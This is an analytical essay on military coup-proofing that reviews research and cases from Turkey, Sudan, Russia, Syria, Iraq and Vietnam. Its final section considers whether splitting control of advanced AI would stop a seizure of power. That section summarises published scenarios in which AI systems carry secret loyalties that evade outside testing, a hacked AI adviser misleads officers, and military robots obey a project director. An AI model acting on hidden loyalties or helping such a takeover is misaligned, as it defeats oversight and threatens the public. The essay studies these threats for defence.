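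Comparing countries with and without rival forces can mislead, because the countries were different to begin with. Suppose that half of 100 rulers face a 20 per cent chance of a coup attempt in a given year, the other half face a 2 per cent chance, and building a guard halves a ruler's chance. If 40 of the endangered rulers and 10 of the safer ones build guards, the 50 rulers with guards can expect a total of 4.1 attempts that year, and the 50 without can expect 2.8. Guards would appear to cause coup attempts, even though every guard makes its ruler safer.

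Belkin and Schofer showed that rulers do behave this way. They built an index of coup risk from the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the regime and whether a coup had succeeded in the previous ten years. They measured civil society by membership of international non-governmental organisations, and legitimacy by ratings of how competitive and well organised a country's politics was. The index covers 167 states between 1960 and 2000. The quarter of cases with the lowest scores had one coup or attempt for every 195 years of government, while the highest quarter had about one every seven years.

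They then tested whether the index predicted counterbalancing in 124 countries between 1966 and 1986. After controlling for wealth, military rule, army size, domestic unrest, ethnic divisions and regional wars, they found that each extra point of coup risk was associated with an extra 0.296 points on their counterbalancing scale (standard error 0.083; 95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.13 to 0.46). The expected level of counterbalancing was about 2.5 points, or one and a half standard deviations, higher in the country with the greatest coup risk than in the country with the least.

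When Belkin and Schofer measured coup risk only by the number of recent coups, the relationship reversed, and countries with more coups appeared to counterbalance less. They suspect this is because successful counterbalancing prevents coups, which makes the best-protected rulers appear to be at low risk, though they accept that there could be other reasons. They did not test whether counterbalancing prevents coups, so their article shouldn't be cited as evidence that it does.

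Later researchers can include a measure of coup risk in their models and compare rulers with similar scores. This helps, but the measures leave out a lot. In one test, Belkin and Schofer's fullest model identified two thirds of the years with a coup or an attempt, and about 78 per cent of its warnings were false alarms. A ruler has information that researchers lack, such as reports from informers and which generals are avoiding him. If he builds a guard because of that information, the guard will seem to have caused the danger that prompted it.

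Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster found in data from 1976 to 2005 that rulers also copy counterbalancing from other states, but only from states with a similar history of coups. Copying therefore doesn't help much with the selection problem, because rulers' decisions to copy are still related to their own risk of a coup.

Plotters also choose whether to attempt a coup, which can bias the evidence on whether counterbalancing makes attempts fail. If a guard scares off the weaker plots, the remaining attempts will mostly be strong ones, and the guard will look less useful than it is. If a new guard instead provokes angry officers into a hasty attempt, more attempts will fail without the ruler being any safer. De Bruin's result on coup success could reflect this second effect, because she also finds that new forces are followed by more attempts. The best evidence against this explanation is in her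 case studies, where counterweight forces fought the plotters, so the guards caused at least some of the failures.

### Why the studies disagree

Some researchers think counterbalancing deters coup attempts. Jonathan Powell makes this argument in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (Powell, 2012), which distinguishes between an army's ability to carry out a coup and its willingness. Rival forces should reduce its ability by making it harder for soldiers to coordinate. Money and equipment should reduce its willingness, although they also make the army more capable if it does act. In his dissertation of the same year, *Coups and Conflict* (Powell, 2012), he tested attempts and successes separately for 1961 to 2008 and concluded that coup-proofing is effective at preventing coups. His definition of coup-proofing includes generous funding and purges as well as rival forces,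 so this conclusion is not about counterbalancing alone.

*The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (Böhmelt and Pilster, 2015) re-examined whether dividing the military into rival organisations lowers the risk that a coup is attempted or succeeds. An earlier statistical study had found no evidence that it does. Powell lists the 2015 article, along with his own from 2012, among the works that find a deterrent effect.

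Even if rival forces deter coups, a ruler can't assume that each additional force will make him safer. The second force makes a large difference because plotters then have to deal with soldiers they don't command. A fifth adds little further protection, and its commander might attempt a coup himself. Suppose that each force has a 2 per cent chance of attempting a coup in a given year, and that an attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success if there is one force, 25 per cent if there are two, 20 per cent if there are three and 18 per cent if there are four. The ruler's yearly risk is then 1.2 per cent with one force, 1.0 per cent with two, 1.2 per cent with three and 1.44 per cent with four. These figures are invented, and the best number of forces would vary by country. They illustrate only that the risk may be lowest with a small number of forces.

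Albrecht is more sceptical in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*. He examined coups from 1950 to 2013 in the Middle East and North Africa, the region from which Quinlivan drew his three successful regimes. Coups became less frequent over time, but a ruler's risk of being overthrown in a coup during his time in office stayed constant, even in regimes that had protected themselves. Albrecht concludes that coup-proofing stops the rapid series of coups that countries like Syria once suffered and gives rulers more time, but does not make officers less inclined to remove them.

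Coups may have become rarer, even though each ruler's risk of eventually falling to one stayed the same, because rulers lasted longer. Suppose half of all rulers eventually fall to a coup. If the average ruler lasts three years, a country will have about ten rulers and five coups in thirty years. If the average is fifteen years, it will have two rulers and one coup. Most rulers would welcome the extra twelve years, so calling coup-proofing a myth seems too strong. Albrecht is right, though, that a long quiet period doesn't prove the danger has gone. He finds that plotters tend to strike either just after a change of ruler or when a ruler has been in power so long that people expect him to go.

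Jerg Gutmann, an economist who reviewed De Bruin's book for PRIO, was also sceptical that counterbalancing prevents coups. His scepticism comes from his own research, including *When to Expect a Coup D'État* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016). That study used extreme bounds analysis, in which researchers rerun a statistical model with different combinations of other variables to see which causes still matter. Gutmann regards De Bruin's findings as consistent with his view, which is reasonable if "prevent" means reducing the number of attempts. He also wanted her to run the same analysis with older measures of counterbalancing and see where the results differ, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from how researchers count forces.

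| Study | Cases | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruin | 110 countries, 1960–2010 (2020 book) | Effect of counterweight forces on attempts, success and escalation | Fewer attempts succeed; attempts are no rarer, and rise after a new force; more escalation |
| Powell (2012) | 1961–2008 | Effect of several kinds of coup-proofing on attempts and success | Coup-proofing prevents coups |
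| Albrecht | Middle East and North Africa, 1950–2013 | Rulers' risk of falling to a coup | Fewer coups, but constant risk for rulers |
| Powell (2017) | Authoritarian regimes, 1971–2011 | Effect of coup-proofing on civil war | More civil war, but only where coup risk is high |
| Belkin and Schofer | 124 countries, 1966–1986 | Effect of coup risk on counterbalancing | Endangered rulers counterbalance more |

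Much of the disagreement disappears when the outcomes are considered separately. De Bruin and Albrecht could both be right, since a guard may defeat many attempts in a ruler's early years and still fail to protect him in his twenty-fifth year in power. The main remaining disagreement is between Powell, who says rival forces reduce the number of attempts, and De Bruin, who says they don't. They use different measures, and neither can observe how much the rulers feared a coup. De Bruin's data describe the forces in more detail, so her result deserves more weight, but the selection problem could easily hide a modest deterrent effect. The evidence that rival forces make attempts more likely to fail is stronger, because it comes from case studies as well as statistics.

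### Turkey, July 2016

In the 1950s Turkey's prime minister, Adnan Menderes, replaced the chief of the general staff and three of the four force commanders, and boasted that he could run the army with non-commissioned officers. Mid-level officers overthrew him in 1960, and the military intervened again in 1971, 1980 and 1997. Ülgül and Demir, who compare Turkish coup-proofing before and after Erdoğan's party came to power in 2002, argue that earlier civilian governments tried to limit the military's influence over politics but had no sustained programme to prevent coups.

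When part of the army attempted another coup on 15 July 2016, the police fought it. The plotters seem to have expected this, because their aircraft bombed the headquarters of the police special operations department outside Ankara and killed more than 40 officers. Police elsewhere resisted and arrested soldiers. The well-armed police force didn't deter the attempt but helped to defeat it, which is close to what De Bruin's research would predict.

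The police had a lot of help in defeating the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey. The plotters started hours early because the intelligence service had received a warning. The chief of the general staff refused to join them even after they took him prisoner, and the commander of the First Army in Istanbul condemned the coup on television. Albrecht found that coups succeed more often when the central military leadership supports them, and most of it didn't support this one. Crowds also went into the streets after Erdoğan appealed to the public by phone. The coup might have failed without the police, though probably more slowly.

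The police might also have sided with the coup if it had come a few years earlier. The government blamed the coup on followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States, who denied any involvement. Gülen's followers had held many posts in the police as well as the army, until the government began to purge the police after a corruption investigation in December 2013. If the government's account is correct, the same network would have had members in both forces before the purge, and separate chains of command give little protection against such a group.

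After the coup, the Turkish government took the gendarmerie, a militarised police force, away from the general staff and put it fully under the interior ministry. Ülgül and Demir think Turkey needs several methods of coup-proofing at once, because any one alone would be too weak against a politically ambitious officer corps.

### Sudan, 2019 to 2023

*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 17 coup attempts in Sudan, of which 6 succeeded. Omar al-Bashir, who took power in a 1989 coup, had good reason to want protection from his army. In 2013 his government formed the Rapid Support Forces out of militias that had fought for it in Darfur. Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, usually known as Hemedti, commanded the new force, which came to answer to Bashir instead of the army's commanders.

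In April 2019, after months of protests, crowds camped outside the army's headquarters in Khartoum. Bashir needed at least one of his several armed services to clear the streets and stand by him. Instead, their leaders jointly removed him, and Hemedti became deputy head of the military council that took over.

De Bruin argues that guards resist coups because they fear for their units, which helps to explain why Hemedti didn't. He had thousands of armed men and his own sources of money, including gold, so the army could not easily disband his force and had good reason to offer him a share of power. He became one of the new rulers. Bashir had also been in office for almost thirty years and seemed about to lose power, which is one of the times when Albrecht expects a coup. A force strong enough to stop the army may also be able to bargain with it.

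That bargain lasted four years. In October 2021 Hemedti and the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, removed the civilians they had been sharing power with. They then had to decide how to merge the Rapid Support Forces into the army. The army wanted this done in about two years, and Hemedti wanted about ten. Once his men were under the army's command, he would have had only promises to protect him. Fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, and the two forces have been at war since.

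Sudan fits De Bruin's warning about civil war, but with a long delay. A researcher who looked only at April 2019 would have recorded a successful coup with little fighting between armed units. Two armies remained in the capital, however, so the risk of civil war that the ruler had created continued after his removal.

### The Wagner mutiny of June 2023

Wagner was a Russian private military company that the state armed and paid. It fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries outside the regular army's command. Other bodies had the job of guarding the Kremlin, including the National Guard, which Vladimir Putin had set up in 2016 under his former bodyguard Viktor Zolotov. Putin did not create Wagner for that purpose, but it was still a rival to the army. Its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, spent months publicly accusing the defence ministry of starving his men of ammunition.

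On 10 June 2023 the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. On 23 June Prigozhin rebelled. His men entered Rostov-on-Don and occupied the headquarters of Russia's southern military district, while another column drove towards Moscow, shot down several military aircraft and got to within about 200 kilometres of the city. The next day he accepted a deal arranged by the president of Belarus and turned his men round. He died in a plane crash two months later.

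It's doubtful that Prigozhin's mutiny was a coup attempt. He said he wanted to remove the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, and denied trying to overthrow Putin. If it was a coup attempt, it failed much as Singh would expect. Hardly any army units joined, and Prigozhin had no way to persuade them that he had already won. But few units on the road to Moscow tried to stop him either, and that includes the National Guard, Russia's counterweight force. Most commanders seem to have waited to see what would happen. The Guard therefore deserves little credit for the mutiny's failure.

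De Bruin's statistics are about armies that resent a new rival. In Russia the rival force, Wagner, rebelled when the army tried to absorb it. The war in Sudan had begun over the same issue two months earlier. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they suggest that dissolving a counterweight force can be as dangerous as creating one, because its commander knows he will never again be as strong as he is now. Putin broke up Wagner after the mutiny, but he did not give up on rival forces. Within days Zolotov announced that the National Guard would receive tanks and other heavy weapons.

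## What coup-proofing costs in war and intelligence

Armies organised to prevent coups often fight badly against foreign enemies. Several practices cause this, and only some of them involve dividing the armed forces. For example, a ruler can ruin a single army by promoting flatterers, or keep two rival armies and promote good officers in both. Only the harm from division is directly relevant to splitting up some other organisation, and it is hard to isolate because most of the regimes researchers have studied used all these practices together.

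### How the damage arises

A second army needs its own recruits, weapons and headquarters. Powell argued in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (2014) that counterbalancing takes resources away from the regular forces and makes it harder for the parts of the military to coordinate. Coordination is harder because the guard has a separate chain of command, which is also what makes it useful against a coup. When a guard brigade and an army brigade fight side by side, the nearest person who can give orders to both may be the ruler. Suppose a request for help passes through three headquarters on the way up to the ruler's office and three more on the way down, and each of the seven offices takes half an hour to handle it. The answer arrives three and a half hours later, when the battle may be over.

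The rival forces can be very good. Quinlivan points out that their soldiers have better weapons and higher pay, and serve longer, which leaves more time for training. Soldiers in the regular army know they have older weapons and less training, and tend to feel inferior. But he thinks the main harm appears when a commander tries to use units from different forces together.

The other harmful practices don't require a second army. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge groups them under promotion, training, command and information. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, describes what a ruler who fears a coup does in each area:

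- He promotes loyal officers, and may also get rid of officers who have proved themselves in combat, because a general who wins battles acquires followers.
- He bans live-fire exercises, or limits how many units can train at once, especially near the capital. An exercise gives plotters an excuse to move troops and weapons.
- He makes even minor tactical decisions himself, and moves officers between posts so often that they can't form bonds with their soldiers.
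- He stops officers of similar rank from talking to one another, since they could use the same conversation to compare battlefield reports or to plan a coup. Officers also learn not to send him bad news.

An army that expects to fight a foreign enemy does the opposite in all four areas. It promotes on merit, trains hard in large and small units, lets field commanders make decisions, and encourages them to share what they know. Talmadge thinks North Vietnam, Israel and the United States have come close to this.

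Some practices are hard to classify because division makes them likely without making them necessary.

| Practice | Harm in war | Does it come from dividing forces? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chains of command | Neighbouring units have no common commander nearby | Yes |
| Paying for a second force | The regular army has less money and fewer good recruits | Yes |
| Best weapons and reserves kept near the capital | Front-line troops fight with older equipment | Partly: the ruler could station the guard, or its weapons, elsewhere |
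| No joint training | Units can't carry out complicated operations together | Partly: rival forces train apart unless somebody makes them train together |
| Orders routed through the ruler | Commanders react too slowly | Partly: he is the only superior the forces share, but he may also meddle within each force |
| Officers forbidden to talk to one another | Units don't learn of threats or of one another's mistakes | No |
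| Promotion by loyalty | Poor officers command | No |

### Syria's tanks in 1973

Shortly before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the Soviet Union supplied several hundred new T-62 tanks to both Egypt and Syria. According to Quinlivan, the Egyptians gave theirs to the brigades that crossed the Suez Canal and led the attack in Sinai. The Syrians gave theirs to two armoured divisions and to Asad's Republican Guard, while the three infantry divisions that made the first assault had older equipment. Those divisions had surprise and a carefully prepared plan, but both advantages were gone by the time most of the T-62s went into action. The Syrians used up the tanks in a series of desperate attempts to break through.

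The Guard did badly. It fought as a single brigade, while the other Syrian formations in the battle were divisions. It seems to have lost much of its T-62 tank force in one attack by two battalions on the third day of the war. The Israelis rated its performance "very mediocre".

Fear of a coup may not fully explain where the tanks went. The Syrians planned to send the modernised divisions through any gap that the infantry opened, and generals who don't fear a coup also keep strong armoured reserves. But after its 1982 war with Israel in Lebanon, Syria again sent its newer tanks, the T-72s, first to units around Damascus and to two armoured divisions, which then passed their old T-62s on to the troops facing Israel.

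A ruler with a rival force doesn't have to deny the regular army the best equipment. Quinlivan found that the Saudis routinely gave their best equipment to the regular units at the front, although they kept the National Guard between those units and the capital. Poor coordination seems harder to avoid. Iraq's army chief of staff during the 1990 invasion of Kuwait later said that the Republican Guard had carried it out without his knowledge.

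### Counting forces and casualties

The main statistical test is Pilster and Böhmelt's *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (2011). They argue that coup-proofing makes soldiers worse leaders, discourages initiative and prevents units from working together, so they expected a country to fight worse the more coup-proofing it did relative to its opponent.

To measure coup-proofing, they calculated the "effective number" of a country's ground forces. Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016), who used the same data in a later study, explain that it rests on the number of troops capable of ground combat in each military organisation. Political scientists developed this kind of measure to count political parties, so that a tiny party would not count as much as a large one. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are each force's share of the troops, the effective number is

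*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …).

A country with one army scores 1, and a country with two equal armies scores 2. If the army has 90 per cent of the troops and a guard has 10 per cent, the score is 1 / (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.2. If Saudi Arabia's nine regular and eight National Guard brigades had all been the same size, the country would have scored almost exactly 2.

The outcome was the loss-exchange ratio, usually defined as enemy losses divided by one's own. An attacker that kills 300 soldiers and loses 200 has a ratio of 1.5. According to Sudduth's (2016) review, *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*, the more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more soldiers it lost for each defender it killed.

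This is good evidence that countries with divided ground forces suffered heavier losses in battle, but weaker evidence that the division caused those losses. Two of the three mechanisms that Pilster and Böhmelt propose, poor leadership and lack of initiative, could come from promoting loyal officers and punishing independent ones. Their measure counts only forces, but a ruler who divides his forces probably does these other things too, so the measure may reflect their effects. Brown, Fariss and McMahon defend the measure partly on the grounds that countries with high scores tend to be those at greatest risk of a coup. That suggests it measures something real, but it also means that these countries differ from others in many ways, including the strength of their political institutions.

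Casualties are also an ambiguous measure of skill. In her doctoral dissertation, *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, Talmadge (2011) points out that an army can suffer few deaths because it is excellent, like the American army in 1991, or because it runs away, like the South Korean army in 1950. Heavy losses may come from incompetence or from a well-trained army's refusal to surrender. Comparing an army's losses with the enemy's corrects for some of this, but terrain, air power and weapon quality also affect the ratio.

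A ruler who keeps adding forces could end up with a weaker army and no extra protection against coups. According to Sudduth, Powell found in 2012 that the number of effective military organisations had no effect on coups, although a larger share of paramilitaries did reduce them. Böhmelt and Pilster found in 2015 that as forces became more divided, coup attempts became less likely and then more likely again, and that division had no relationship with whether attempts succeeded. De Bruin's more detailed data, however, do show an effect on success.

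### North and South Vietnam

*The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge, 2015) closely compares the armies of two pairs of countries at war, North and South Vietnam and Iran and Iraq. None of the four was a democracy, so democracy cannot explain differences in how their armies fought. Talmadge also distinguishes fighting well from winning, since Germany fought well in both world wars but lost both. She defines an effective army as one whose units stay together under fire, whose soldiers have mastered basic tactics, and whose commanders can combine infantry, armour and artillery in complicated operations.

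North and South Vietnam had similar population sizes and levels of economic development, and they shared a colonial history. South Vietnam also received enormous American aid. To limit the effect of American troops on the comparison, Talmadge looked at battles in which the United States did little or no ground fighting. North Vietnamese units consistently fought better. She attributes much of the difference to the four practices, which the North used to build a capable army and the South used to protect its rulers.

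Talmadge's best evidence is South Vietnam's 1st Division. The country's leaders generally spared it the restrictions they put on the rest of the army, and it fought far better than the other divisions at Hue in 1968, in Laos in 1971 and against the North's Easter Offensive in 1972. Talmadge thinks an outside observer would have struggled to tell it apart from a North Vietnamese division. Its soldiers came from the same society as the rest of the army and had no communist indoctrination, so ideology can't explain why they fought better. Other units also improved after they got new leaders and retraining in 1972.

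The theory doesn't fully explain the final collapse of 1975. The 1st Division did no better than other units, as Talmadge acknowledges, while the 18th Division, which had no reputation for fighting well, fought hard at Xuan Loc. She also allows that nationalism may have helped the North indirectly, by making its leaders feel secure enough to leave their officers alone. If so, the four practices were partly a symptom of weak political support, which would have damaged the South's army anyway.

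The Vietnamese evidence is mainly about how rulers treat officers within an army. It suggests that this treatment can do great damage without a rival force, but it is little help in estimating how much damage a rival force does by itself.

### How Iraq learned to fight

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 with an army that Saddam Hussein had organised to keep him in power. He had replaced senior commanders he distrusted with junior men from his party and home region. *When Strongmen Invade, They Bring Their Pathologies With Them* (Bharadvaj and Woods, 2022) quotes an Iraqi general who recalled that nine divisions had advanced along nine roads, with no main line of attack. Some air force personnel thought they were preparing for an exercise until a few hours before the war, so their aircraft carried the wrong bombs and fuel loads. Saddam interfered in details as small as the size of trenches,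 and had soldiers executed for retreating. The Iranians flooded 150 Iraqi tanks up to their turrets by opening the gates on a river.

Iran couldn't exploit these failures for long. It was richer than Iraq and had three times the population, but its new revolutionary rulers distrusted the regular army they had inherited from the Shah. Talmadge finds that regular units, which had trained with the Americans in the 1970s, were more skilled in the first battles than the revolutionary volunteers. The leadership nevertheless gave the volunteers most of the credit, pushed the regulars aside and never properly combined the two forces. This comes closer than anything in Vietnam to showing that dividing the forces made them fight worse, though Iran was also purging its officers at the time. From about 1982 to 1986 the war was a stalemate.

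In February 1986 the Iranians captured the Fao peninsula, Iraq's main outlet to the Persian Gulf, and Iraqi counter-attacks failed to retake it. Saddam then began to apply something close to Talmadge's war-fighting practices to the Republican Guard, while keeping most of the old restrictions on everyone else. Competent officers could now rise in the Guard, units trained seriously in large formations, and commanders had more freedom to plan and to report problems. The Guard's expansion from March 1987 also brought in competent men from the army.

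The results began to show in April 1988, when Iraqi troops who had rehearsed on ground built to resemble their objectives retook the Fao peninsula in less than two days. The same army had failed to recover it two years earlier. Iraq won a series of battles over the next three months, and Iran accepted a ceasefire that summer.

In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (2013), Talmadge used captured Iraqi documents to argue that Saddam took the risk because losing to Iran had come to look more dangerous than trusting his officers. He may also have had less to fear from them than before. Talmadge and Piplani found in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (2016) that the risk of a coup declines during long wars between states, and they argue that such wars close off many of the ways plotters organise.

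Bharadvaj and Woods are less impressed by the reforms. They think Iraq survived mainly because it had foreign support and other governments ignored what it was doing. Iraq also used chemical weapons on a large scale, including in the attack on Fao. Iran was exhausted by then, and the United States Navy was fighting Iranian forces in the Gulf. These things surely helped Iraq win, but they explain less well why the Guard improved more than other Iraqi units, which had the same allies and the same exhausted enemy. The Guard also received better men and equipment, though, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the new practices.

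Saddam kept the Guard separate from the army, and the two fought together in the main offensives of 1988. The army became more effective because he changed how he treated the soldiers in one of these rival forces, which suggests that his earlier restrictions had done more harm than the separation itself. Quinlivan adds that rival forces can cooperate if the ruler trusts the commanders, the staff have time to plan, and the battle moves slowly enough for information to pass between them. The Iraqis chose when and where to attack in 1988, but in 1991 the American-led coalition made those choices, and the Iraqi army suffered a crushing defeat.

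### Can a ruler avoid the trade-off?

Quinlivan and Talmadge disagree about whether rulers who fear coups want skilled officers. Quinlivan argues that expertise makes officers more cautious about coups. Talmadge replies that such rulers usually limit their armies' skill, because a force that can carry out a complicated attack can also seize the capital.

Quinlivan and Talmadge may be describing different kinds of skill. Quinlivan cites the cadet academies and staff colleges that Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia all built, and he says their regimes encouraged strictly technical expertise while trying to destroy the officers' loyalty to one another. Talmadge is more concerned with field exercises, in which whole units practise together. A ruler could send a colonel to staff college and still forbid him to take his brigade out with live ammunition. The brigade then wouldn't know how to carry out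 an attack, even though its colonel knew what one required.

Talmadge doubts that many frightened rulers would let the regular army train and promote as it likes, even with a strong guard to protect them. Even a very good guard can't be certain of beating a professional army, so rulers usually restrict the army as well. Stalin had a large separate force in the NKVD, the Soviet interior ministry and secret police, but he still purged the army's officers in the late 1930s. After the German invasion became the greater danger, he loosened some of his controls on the army but, like Saddam, kept his separate security forces. The army then performed better, with help from Allied supplies.

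Dan Reiter, who studies how political systems affect war, is more optimistic. He argued in 2020 that rulers can sometimes strengthen political control without weakening the army, if they choose the right methods. Some of Talmadge's own examples support him. As she notes, David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, kept intense personal control over the officer corps, and the Israeli army fought very well. The Communist Party has interfered constantly in the Chinese army, which did well against the Americans in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962, but poorly against Vietnam in 1979. These cases suggest that the kind of control matters, rather than the amount. But none of them shows that a country can divide its army into armed rivals without weakening it.

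Rulers can also accept a weaker army and look for protection elsewhere. Brown, Fariss and McMahon found in worldwide data from 1970 to 2001 that governments with coup-proofed armies tried to make up for the lost strength with alliances and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They cite Iraq's chemical weapons as an example, since Saddam feared that a larger conventional army would endanger him at home. This may help the ruler, but neighbouring countries then face a government with a weak army and chemical weapons.

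Coup-proofing may also leave some of a state's forces weak and others strong. Powell notes in a 2017 study of civil war that the regular forces often wither while the guards remain well armed and well trained. An outsider who judges the whole country by its conscripts alone, or by its guards alone, will misjudge its military strength.

### Russia in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 reminded many analysts of these armies. Bharadvaj and Woods wrote three months into the war that Russia had the same problems with promotion, training, command and information as Iraq in 1980. Vladimir Putin and Saddam Hussein both expected to win within days, and neither had prepared for a long war. Russia first attacked from several directions, and no single general seems to have commanded the whole operation until April. Many soldiers learned only at the last moment that they were going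 to war. National Guard units drove towards Kyiv with riot gear, apparently because planners expected to occupy the city rather than fight for it.

It's hard to say how much of this came from coup-proofing. Putin had a good reason to keep the plan secret from his own army, since American intelligence agencies were publishing what they could learn about it. Corruption and a low opinion of the Ukrainians would also produce a bad plan. Bharadvaj and Woods argue from a parallel between two invasions and do not measure how much coup-proofing contributed to either. Russian troops also improved in some respects, and in 2023 they held prepared defensive lines against a Ukrainian counter-offensive, though defending a fixed line requires less coordination than a rapid advance on a capital.

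The clearest harm from dividing the forces was the feud between Wagner and the defence ministry while both were fighting for Bakhmut, a city in eastern Ukraine. Each could gain by making the other look incompetent, and only Putin had authority over both. Wagner was still among the more effective Russian forces in that battle, though huge numbers of the prisoners it had recruited were killed. This fits Quinlivan's view that a rival force may fight well while the military as a whole becomes harder to direct.

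### Rival intelligence agencies

A ruler who relies on one secret police chief may learn only what the chief wants him to know. Competing agencies can correct one another, but the political scientist Sheena Greitens found that they also have serious disadvantages. Her book *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) examines Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea under authoritarian rule.

Greitens argues that rulers can't organise their security agencies to guard well against both coups and popular uprisings. A ruler who mainly fears a coup wants several agencies that watch each other, staffed from a narrow group he trusts. If he mainly fears an uprising, he does better with one coordinated system that recruits from all parts of society, because it can find out what ordinary people are planning. Rulers tend to organise against whichever threat worries them more when they take power, and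 the arrangement is hard to change afterwards.

Coup-proofing worsens intelligence about the public. Rival agencies withhold information because sharing it would help a competitor, and several may follow the same suspect while nobody follows another. Officers from a small, favoured group have few friends or relatives among the people they watch, so they can't easily tell an organiser from a bystander. As a result, they arrest, torture or kill many more people than a better-informed service would. Competition makes this worse if each agency tries to impress the ruler by being tougher than the others.

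In Taiwan the violence declined as the security agencies became more unified. When the Nationalist government retreated to the island in 1949 after losing the Chinese civil war, it brought rival military and party security services. Its troops had killed thousands of Taiwanese after an uprising in 1947, and arrests and executions continued into the 1950s. Chiang Kai-shek gradually put the services under the supervision of his son, Chiang Ching-kuo. The services coordinated their work and built networks of informers in Taiwanese society. The state remained a dictatorship, but it became better informed and came to rely more on surveillance and less on killing.

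By contrast, Ferdinand Marcos, who declared martial law in the Philippines in 1972, came to depend on relatives and on officers from his home region. He relied most on Fabian Ver, who ran both Marcos's personal security force and an intelligence agency. Ver's rivalry with other commanders divided the security forces, and killings of suspected opponents increased. The killings helped the communist rebels find recruits.

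In South Korea, rivalry between agencies led to the ruler's death. In October 1979 large protests broke out in Busan and Masan. Kim Jae-gyu, the head of the Korean Central Intelligence Agency, later testified that he had told President Park Chung-hee that the protesters had wide public support, while Cha Ji-chul, the chief of the presidential guard, pressed for a violent response. The rivalry between the two men was real, though Kim had an obvious motive to present himself this way at his trial. On 26 October he shot both Cha and Park over dinner. Chun Doo-hwan, who ran the military's security agency, led the investigation and used that position to seize control of the army in December. The following May he sent paratroopers against demonstrators in Gwangju. Their brutality turned a student protest into an armed uprising, and soldiers killed well over a hundred civilians.

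We can't rule out other explanations with evidence from only three countries. In Taiwan, for example, killings may have fallen partly because the government had already executed or imprisoned its most determined opponents. The changes within each country are stronger evidence than a comparison between countries would be, because each country's culture and much of its political history stayed the same while its agencies changed.

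The effects of having many agencies are hard to separate from the effects of staffing them with a favoured few, because rulers who fear coups usually do both. Narrow recruitment leaves the agencies with little information, and rivalry makes them hoard it. A government that divided its intelligence work among several agencies but recruited for all of them from the whole population would avoid the shortage of information. It would still need some way to make the agencies share what they knew, and whoever ran that system would have access to more information than any of them.

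## Would split control stop a seizure of power?

Whether split control would stop a seizure of power depends on who attempts it. It would probably help against the ambitious head of one agency. It would help less against the people who build the AI, and very little against a president who commands all the agencies. No state has divided an AGI project among rival agencies, so any assessment has to draw on research on coups, published scenarios, and evidence about current AI systems.

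### How AI could help a small group seize a state

Anyone who wants to take over a state today needs many people to help, or at least to stand aside. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this need, so that a very small group or even one person could stage a coup in an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and they acknowledge that the systems of 2025 fell far short of this.

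They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level AI system. They divided the computing power such a company might have, about 10²³ operations a second, by estimates of what the human brain uses, which run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The calculation assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as the brain does. The range is a guess about scale, but even a million copies would outnumber most armies.

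Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. First, an AI workforce could be openly loyal to one office holder. A government under pressure from a foreign rival might buy military robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when the two conflict. Second, an AI system could have a secret loyalty. A company's chief executive could order AI researchers to build one into the next model, which would pass it on to its successors, and the armed forces could eventually buy one of those. Third, a few people could gain exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's, perhaps because the government had restricted it on national security grounds.

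Military AI offers the most direct routes from these dangers to a coup:

- Robots carry out a leader's unlawful order because their designers gave him too much authority over them.
- Robots with a secret loyalty obey somebody outside the chain of command.
- Somebody with much better hacking tools than everyone else takes control of robots that the armed forces already use.
- Somebody uses AI to design and build a private force before anyone notices.

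Someone seizing power wouldn't need to control the whole army. In examples that Davidson and colleagues take from De Bruin's book, 60 soldiers removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Forces that small can win only if the other units don't intervene.

AI could also help with an ordinary coup. In one of the scenarios, plotters hack the AI adviser that most officers use and have it tell them all at once that the coup has broad support and can't be stopped. This would be a faster version of the false radio announcement in Singh's account of how coups succeed.

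These are scenarios, not forecasts. Davidson and colleagues don't say how many leaders would want to seize power this way, and armed forces may be more careful with robots than the scenarios assume. But each scenario depends on someone controlling a particular thing, such as the training process or the robots' command structure, so we can ask whether dividing that control would hinder a seizure of power.

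### The head of an agency

Davidson and colleagues imagine that in 2030 the United States puts all its most advanced AI development into a single project, Project Prometheus, under a director, Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and uses them to make every later system secretly loyal to him. Outside organisations test the systems but find nothing, because nobody else has AI good enough to detect the loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders the army's robots to surround the White House.

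This is close to the problem that counterbalancing was meant to solve, with Reeves in the place of a disloyal general. Duplicate projects, in which each agency has its own complete AI system, would make his plan much harder to carry out. A second agency would have the skills and the AI to examine the robots before they entered service. If Reeves acted anyway, that agency could help the army disable the robots and could tell commanders that he had not yet won. The hacked adviser would also be less dangerous, because officers who consulted two independent systems would get conflicting advice.

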